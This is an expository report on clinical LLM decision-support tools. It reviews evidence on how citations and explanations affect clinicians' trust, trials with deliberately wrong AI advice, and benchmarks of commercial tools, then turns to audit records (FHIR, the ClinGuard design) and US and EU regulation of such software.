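The physicians would have been right 87.5% of the time if they had accepted every answer from CORA without reading anything. If they had accepted an answer only when a passage seemed to support it, and otherwise kept their own, they would have been right 84.1% of the time. Checking lowered their accuracy in this experiment because they rejected some right answers that seemed unsupported. This is not a general argument against checking, because CORA was more accurate than these physicians on these questions, and a clinician who is more accurate than the software would make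 more mistakes by accepting every answer. The score also counts every mistake equally, whereas a clinician would reject several harmless suggestions to catch one dangerous dose.

### Citations and explanations can raise trust by themselves

Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), in which people reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were randomly selected. Random citations rarely support the answer, so their presence alone must have raised trust. The participants were not experts, and clinicians may be less likely to trust an answer because it cites an irrelevant paper, at least if they open the paper.

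A more useful form of citation links each claim to the guideline passage behind it. Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026), cited by Vladika and colleagues, tested this format in a randomised trial using cancer treatment recommendations. Clinicians trusted the recommendations substantially more when the software split them into single claims with links to guidelines than when it used traditional explanations.

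Whether that rise in trust is good depends on which recommendations clinicians trusted more, and Vladika and colleagues do not report separate figures for right and wrong ones. Suppose a tool gives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and clinicians accept 60% of both kinds. They accept 54 right recommendations and six wrong ones. If a new format raises acceptance to 80% for both kinds, they accept 72 right ones and eight wrong ones. More patients get good advice, but clinicians also accept a third more wrong recommendations and are no better at telling the two apart. An average trust score would also rise if clinicians had become more discerning, so the rise alone does not show which change occurred.

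Errors that an automatic check misses would reach the clinician as single, neatly worded claims, possibly with a guideline link beside them.

Developers often treat trust as the goal. For example, *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) describes a randomised evaluation of UroBot, a urology chatbot that shows references and previews of the source text next to its answers. Previews help because they make checking faster, but a trial of them should also count how many wrong answers clinicians catch.

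Clinicians can also distrust advice and still follow it. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases each, with AI recommendations that were deliberately wrong about half the time. The participants rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, so they had some sense of the errors. They still accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%), compared with 568 of 680 right ones (84%).

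They did so even though they lost points for accepting bad advice and learned after every case whether the recommendation had been correct. The result needs some caution because the participants came from a paid online panel and self-reported their profession, most were nurses, who do not usually make such diagnoses alone, and half of the cases had a 45-second time limit. But it shows that a trust rating is a poor substitute for recording what clinicians do.

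Earlier research on other kinds of explanation supports this. In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians predictions from a systematically biased AI model. The predictions made their diagnoses less accurate, and adding explanations of what the model had relied on did not significantly reduce the harm. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from such experiments that nearly every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them to tell good advice from bad. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 studies, which found that explanations can lead clinicians to trust incorrect recommendations too much.

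### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

The trial in which about 70% of physicians consulted the chatbot also directly tested automation bias with an LLM. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious errors inserted. According to NEJM Clinician, the group given the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Bad advice can affect only those who read it, so the effect on the physicians who consulted ChatGPT was probably larger than the group average.

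*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect support reduced accuracy below the level the professionals reached without AI. The comparison with no AI is needed to show that bad advice is worse than none, because a gap between good and bad advice could come entirely from the benefit of good advice.

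Chanda and colleagues point out that the ChatGPT suggestions were shown without evidence. The physicians therefore had to rely on their own knowledge to notice errors, and the trial can't show whether citations would have helped.

Another approach is to warn clinicians about specific answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in the use of AI received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians, the control group, saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings and traffic lights were based on the average judgement of three LLMs from different families. The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher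 than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging, because it suggests that physicians can use a hint about where to look. But the benefit could be small, and because the trial tested both cues together, either might account for it. The overall score also combines cases with right and wrong recommendations, so it doesn't show how physicians do when the traffic light is green and the recommendation is wrong, which is the most important case for safety. This would happen if all three LLMs made the same mistake, and the green light might then reassure physicians just as a passage that only seems supportive does.

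### What tests of commercial products measure

Companies sell clinical AI tools partly on their citations, but the two largest recent comparisons of these products judged other things.

The first study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) had posted an earlier version with older models, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, the previous December. The published version compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which is made by the publisher of a widely used medical reference work. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* lists three tests: 500 exam questions, 500 items from the HealthBench benchmark, and 100 real queries from clinicians. For the clinicians' queries, 12 practising clinicians made 1,800 annotations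 without knowing which system had written each answer. The general models did better on all three tests, and the specialised tools performed at about the level of the AI summaries in Google Search.

The clinicians graded the answers to the real queries on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. That list does not include citations, so an answer with irrelevant sources could have received the same grade as one with excellent sources if the advice was equally good.

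The conflict of interest that OpenEvidence alleged, if real, could have influenced which tests the researchers chose, but blinding limits how much it could have influenced the clinicians' grades. Blinding is difficult with products like these because the style of the citations can reveal which tool wrote an answer, and removing the citations would hide the feature that is supposed to distinguish the tool.

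A more technical objection is that, in an early version of the comparison, the researchers typed questions into the clinical tools through a browser. This may have affected the results, because the same product can give different answers in a browser than through the programming interface that developers use.

The second comparison, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), provides evidence for such a difference. This team, which is separate from the developers of SourceCheckup, got lower scores from manual testing in every case where they had both kinds of result, although they ran the two kinds of test at different times.

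NOHARM is a benchmark built from 100 real cases in which a generalist wrote to a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants with details changed. For each case, specialists rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic, by how far the benefit outweighed the harm. A system loses marks for recommending a harmful action or omitting a necessary one. Across the main set of 20 LLMs and four clinical RAG tools, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The share for doing nothing was 37%.

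Here the clinical tools had the lowest error rates and, as a group, beat the four best general models. This is the opposite of the *Nature Medicine* result, but both could be right because the two comparisons used different tasks, versions and scoring rules. A clinical tool might do worse than a general model on exam questions but better at writing a complete plan for a complicated patient.

NOHARM scores the recommended actions, not the sources cited for them. More than 80% of the severe errors in the study were omissions, which clinicians would seldom discover by opening the links. Even perfect checking of cited claims would therefore miss most of the severe errors.

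#### Physicians who left out good advice

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 generalist physicians. Each wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases: two with conventional resources only, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources, including commercial clinical tools. The physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, and the gap was wider between those who actually used AI and those who did not.

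The physicians with AI still scored below the best LLMs working alone. They often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. According to Wu and colleagues, plans that included those suggestions would have outperformed both the physicians and the AI as they had used it. Leaving out good suggestions is the opposite of automation bias, and researchers who look only for AI errors that physicians accepted would miss it.

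Good citations might help here. The physicians who tested CORA adopted correct advice far more often when a passage seemed to support it, and perhaps some physicians who used GPT-5.4 rejected good suggestions because they saw no evidence for them. But the researchers scored the finished plans, not whether the physicians had looked at sources, so this explanation remains untested.

For each evaluation, the role of citations was as follows:

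| Evaluation | What the researchers scored | Did they score citations? |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature Medicine* comparison, real queries | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity | Not among the listed criteria |
| NOHARM benchmark | Benefit and harm of recommended actions | No |
| NOHARM randomised study | Physicians' management plans | No |
| Lotan and colleagues' study of OpenEvidence | Whether references exist and are correctly attributed | Yes, but not whether they support the claims |

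Chanda and colleagues cite a systematic review of 519 studies of LLMs in health care, over 95% of which used accuracy as their main measure. A hospital choosing between two products can therefore find rankings of their accuracy, but those rankings won't show which product's mistakes are easier to catch.

### Checking is hardest where clinicians know least

A reader needs some knowledge of the subject to notice that a source doesn't fit. In the rosacea example, a dermatologist would probably think of pregnancy at once, but a doctor who rarely treats rosacea might notice only that the passage names the right disease and the right drug. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify independently.

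Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

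Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a more reassuring result. Physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady when an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation, though medical students were noticeably more deferential. The two experiments do not necessarily conflict, because Dratsch and colleagues first built up participants' confidence in the system, and categorising a mammogram takes a fine judgement for which a reader can't look up the answer. In both experiments, less experienced participants were easier to mislead.

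Less experienced physicians often have the most to gain from an LLM's help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from an LLM significantly improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. When the LLM's answers were biased, much of that gain disappeared, and having the model reason further did not restore it.

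Clinicians also tend to seek advice where they are least able to judge it. In the JAMA study of OpenEvidence, as many as 88% of emergency physicians' questions concerned other specialties. The doctors Super and colleagues interviewed said they used LLMs for rare and difficult cases and for specialist knowledge they lacked. One Dutch general practitioner explained that a hospital specialist used to take a couple of days to answer a question, whereas an LLM gives suggestions straight away. But the specialist was also the person most likely to notice that a cited study didn't apply to the patient.

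## Records for auditors and what the law requires

When a clinician misses an error in the system's answer, the next chance to find it often comes months later, after a patient has been harmed or a safety committee has sampled cases. The auditor then has to reconstruct the answer from whatever records the developer and the hospital kept.

### What an auditor needs

| Record | What the auditor can learn from it |
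|---|---|
| The question as typed and the patient data the software read | Whether the software lacked a fact, such as the patient's weight |
| The versions of the model and its instructions | Whether the hospital is still using the version that made the mistake |
| The passages the search returned, in order, including those it discarded | Whether the software found contrary evidence |
| The edition of each document in the collection | Whether the answer matched the guidance in force that day |
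| The output as it appeared on the screen | What the clinician read |
| The clinician's actions, including sources opened and orders signed | Whether the advice affected the patient's care |

An auditor needs the discarded passages to explain an omission. If an answer left out a trial that found harm, the collection may not have included the trial, the search may have ranked it too low, or it may have reached the LLM without affecting the answer. The developer would have to fix each fault differently.

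Suppose the clinician treating the 82-year-old patient asked about apixaban in March. The software recommended 2.5 mg, the clinician prescribed it, and nobody saved the answer. The developer replaced the LLM in June, and the patient had a stroke in October. In November, an auditor types in the same question. The new model applies the label's two-of-three rule correctly and recommends 5 mg, but the chart shows a prescription for half that. The auditor could reasonably conclude that the clinician ignored the software's advice, when the clinician had prescribed the dose it wrongly recommended in March.

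Letting the software read the current chart could mislead the auditor in the opposite direction. If the patient's creatinine has risen from 1.2 to 1.6 mg/dL since March, the patient now meets two criteria and 2.5 mg is the right dose, so the software would seem to have been right all along. Replacing the old edition of the label in the collection with a new one could cause the same confusion.

Auditors need a saved copy of the output to see what the clinician saw. Restoring the old model and documents would help, but the same input can still produce a different output, as it sometimes did with Decision2Care.

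### Provenance and audit events in FHIR

Hospitals already have a common format for part of this record. It is called Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) and is published by HL7, which sets standards for health data. FHIR divides a medical record into units called resources, such as a laboratory result or a prescription.

Two types of resource are meant for tracing. A Provenance resource describes when and how another resource came about, including who or what took part and which inputs they used. For the apixaban prescription, it could name the clinician and the software as participants, and the creatinine result and the drug label as inputs. An AuditEvent resource is a security log entry that records when a person or program did something with data, including reading it. If the software read the creatinine result at 10:14 and the clinician then prescribed nothing, an AuditEvent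 could still show that the software had read the result.

FHIR has a place for this information but doesn't require developers to collect it. A developer can link a prompt or a retrieved passage to a Provenance resource as a document, or leave both out. The list of inputs is also only a declaration. Naming the drug label as an input shows that the software received the label, but not that the label influenced the dose.

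### ClinGuard's decision record

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) propose a much fuller record in *ClinGuard*, a design from Duke University for coordinating care, such as moving a patient from hospital to a nursing facility. ClinGuard does not give clinical advice. An LLM proposes an action, and separate software with fixed rules approves it, sends it back for revision, or blocks it and refers it to a person.

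The software stores a decision record for every proposal. In the paper's worked example, the LLM proposes sending a patient's papers to a nursing facility, but a required screening form is missing. The record contains the rule that failed, its version number and the reason it failed. It also lists two facilities that the system rejected, one because nobody had confirmed what care it could provide and the other because it was outside the insurer's network. An auditor could therefore see why the papers did not go out and why the system rejected both facilities.

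To reveal later tampering, ClinGuard links the records with hashes. A hash is a short code computed from data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. Each entry includes the hash of the one before:

*h*ᵢ = hash(entry *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

If someone edits entry 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. But a person who controls the whole system could recompute every later hash or delete the latest entries. ClinGuard's design therefore requires the hospital to send the newest hash to an outside party at regular intervals. These measures don't make an entry true, so if the chart contained the wrong weight, the chain would preserve that error.

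ClinGuard's record would still leave gaps for someone auditing a cited answer. The worked example stores a hash of the patient's data and pointers to it, but not the values themselves. One pointer is a search for the patient's most recent creatinine. In the apixaban case, that search would return 1.2 in March and 1.6 in November. An auditor could tell from the hash that the data had changed but could not recover the 1.2, so the hospital would also have to keep a copy of the data. The published lists of fields include the exact build of the checking software but not the version of the LLM or its instructions, although Wu and colleagues say that replacing the LLM requires a newly recorded version. The record also omits the passages that a search discarded, though it includes rejected options.

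Nobody has used ClinGuard in live care. Wu and colleagues tested it on artificial patients and past hospital records by introducing five kinds of fault into each proposal, such as an invented policy number or a task falsely marked as complete. The software caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in the artificial cases and 87.4% of 500 in the hospital records. They derived the faults from the checks the software was built to make, so the result shows that the checks work but does not show that they would catch the errors that arise on a ward. None of the proposals reached approval, partly because the test records lacked required documents, so the tests also cannot show how well ClinGuard handles a proposal that should be approved. The team plans a randomised trial at Duke. Three of its members are inventors on a pending patent application for the system.

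### The US condition on reviewing the basis

US law encourages developers to make recommendations reviewable by offering a way out of regulation. In 2016 Congress added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this provision, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not process medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
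2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or published studies.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails a condition can still be lawful, but the FDA may regulate it as a device. The fourth condition requires that the software be intended to let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, but it does not require them to do so. Experiments show that clinicians often accept wrong advice even when they have read the evidence.

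FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the conditions. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the fourth condition in other ways, but the FDA recommends that they provide:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the data it needs and the quality those data must have
- a plain-language account of how it was developed and validated, including the data and the study results
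- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values

A list of citations would cover little of this. The FDA recommends identifying the sources, for example by giving a guideline's date or version, but it also says that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, such as by matching the patient's data to a guideline's criteria. If the display showed 82 years, 71 kg and 1.2 mg/dL next to the label's three thresholds, the clinician would see the apixaban mistake at once. With only a link, the clinician has to find the thresholds and make the comparison.

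The FDA also considers how much time the clinician has. Software intended for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. This rule is sensible, but it depends on the intended use, and an emergency physician with only a few minutes may still open a tool that its developer intended for unhurried reference.

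#### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. The most important change concerns software that gives one recommendation instead of a list. The FDA still interprets the third condition as excluding a specific treatment directive. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency now intends not to enforce device requirements. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider.

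Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes the FDA's 2026 guidance as a relaxation of the 2022 version. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental shift, because many existing policies remain. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

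The change matters for LLM tools because they often answer a dosing question with a single dose. A clinician who sees a list of options is reminded that there is a choice to make. A single wrong dose can look as authoritative as a right one, so the clinician has more need to be able to review the basis for it.

### The end of the federal labels

Another US rule required information about the software itself. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

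Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data and how well it performs. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a definition of predictive tools broad enough to include an LLM, since it covers any model that learns from training data and produces a recommendation.

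The rule applied only to tools supplied as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. This left a large gap, because a service that a clinician opened on a separate website did not need a label.

ONC has now abolished these requirements. In December 2025 it proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026, removes 14 and revises seven. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that, from 28 December 2026, one revision ends all source-attribute requirements and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

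Certified software will no longer have to identify the publication behind a decision support tool based on published evidence. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists a bibliographic citation among the source attributes for such tools, along with the developer, the funding source and the revision dates.

National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) advises developers of predictive tools to check the duties they still have under customer contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination law.

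### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. Clinical software can fall into this category if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. EU device law generally requires this assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Software can also be high-risk if the Act lists its use, such as triaging emergency patients or deciding who is eligible for public healthcare. A tool that only searches the literature, without advising on a particular patient, may not meet either condition.

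Four articles bear on whether a person can check a recommendation:

| Article | Duty | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | For clinical systems, the article does not list what each entry must contain |
| 13, information | The developer must give the hospital instructions covering accuracy, known risks and how to interpret the output | This is mostly information about the system, not about one answer |
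| 14, human oversight | A person must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it | The person need not check the cited evidence |
| 86, explanation | Someone seriously affected by a decision can ask for the system's role in it and the decision's main elements | It covers listed uses, so a medical device with no listed use is outside it |

The Act is more specific about logs for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For a clinical tool, the equivalent entries would be the document collection, the patient's data and the clinician who reviewed the answer, but Article 12 does not require them. An auditor could therefore find that a compliant log records when the system ran but not which passages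 it retrieved.

Other articles require developers and hospitals to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. In the apixaban example, the audit takes place eight months after the answer, so a hospital that keeps logs only for the minimum period would already have deleted them.

Most patients will not benefit from Article 86. Under the article, a patient whom an AI system has placed low in an emergency queue could ask for an explanation, but one whose doctor chose a dose with the help of an AI medical device generally could not.

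None of this has taken full effect. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the Act, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

Bouzinier and colleagues say the EU and US frameworks expect organisations to show how a decision was reached and why the process deserves trust, which is more than these provisions require. Meeting the FDA's fourth condition is a way to avoid device regulation, and the AI Act requires logs but leaves their contents largely open. Wu and colleagues say that ClinGuard meets the Act's requirements on oversight and logging, but this is their own assessment of a system that no hospital uses.

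### The rules against the seven questions

For the questions that a full check of a recommendation has to settle, these rules provide the following:

| Question | Can a reader settle it from a list of citations? | Closest provision |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Yes | The FDA recommends identifying sources and making them available |
| Is it about the right drug, disease and population? | Yes, by opening the source | The FDA recommends describing the data so that clinicians can judge whether they represent their patients |
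| Does it support the statement? | Yes, by comparing the two | None specific to citations |
| Is the statement as cautious as the source? | Yes, by comparing the two | None specific to citations |
| Did the answer leave out contrary evidence? | No | The FDA recommends using inputs that do not omit material information |
| Does the conclusion fit this patient? | No | The FDA recommends showing relevant patient data and gaps in it |
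| Did the source influence the output? | No | The FDA suggests showing how the software applied its logic |

A list of citations satisfies only the recommendation to identify sources, and only if the reader can access them. None of these provisions requires anyone to check the citations in a particular answer. A developer could supply real, dated and accessible sources for every sentence without measuring how often the sources support the text.

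The rules for medical devices require evidence of performance, which may reveal that a tool gives too many wrong recommendations. But testing a tool's recommendations would not detect cases where it recommends the right dose but cites the wrong paper. No provision discussed here requires a developer to remove or alter a source to see whether the output changes. Clinicians remain professionally responsible for whether a treatment fits the patient, even when they use software.

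### The case for lighter and for stricter duties

ONC argued that the labels had not been shown to be clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) adds that certified developers will have more time to meet healthcare providers' specific needs. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that the US government expects the whole rule, of which the labels are only one part, to save more than $1.5 billion. Strict duties could also delay useful tools, and physicians in randomised studies have made better decisions with AI than without it.

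Opponents of the change replied that someone still has to do the checking. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the labels to nutrition labels on food. According to Legal 500, commenters on the overall proposed rule warned that healthcare providers would have to verify products' capabilities themselves and negotiate to keep existing functions. ONC's analysis assumes that developers will invest their savings in new technology instead of lowering prices, so hospitals could take on this work without paying less for the software. Small practices probably lack the staff and bargaining power that a large hospital may have for this work.

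Both sides are partly right. Labels that show which patients a developer used to test a model help a hospital decide whether to buy it, but they do little to help a clinician tell whether the dose on the screen is right. A lack of demonstrated clinical benefit is therefore a weak reason to remove information that buyers and auditors could use, though restoring the labels would not have exposed the apixaban mistake.

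A duty to keep a record of each answer would help auditors more. Keeping these records seems to add little computing time. In ClinGuard's tests, checking and recording took less than 1% of the time for each transaction, and the LLM took nearly all the rest. Complete records have more serious drawbacks. They contain sensitive patient data that someone could steal or misuse, and clinicians may object to software that logs which sources they open. A strict requirement to record everything can also stop the software from working. ClinGuard authorises no action if it cannot write to its log, which protects the audit trail but could delay a patient's transfer when the log fails.

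US hospitals can already ask for such records in their contracts. A useful clause would require the vendor to save each answer, the patient data behind it and the ranked list of passages for as long as the hospital keeps the patient's chart. The vendor would also have to give notice before changing the model, so the hospital could run a fixed set of test questions on both versions and see which recommendations change.
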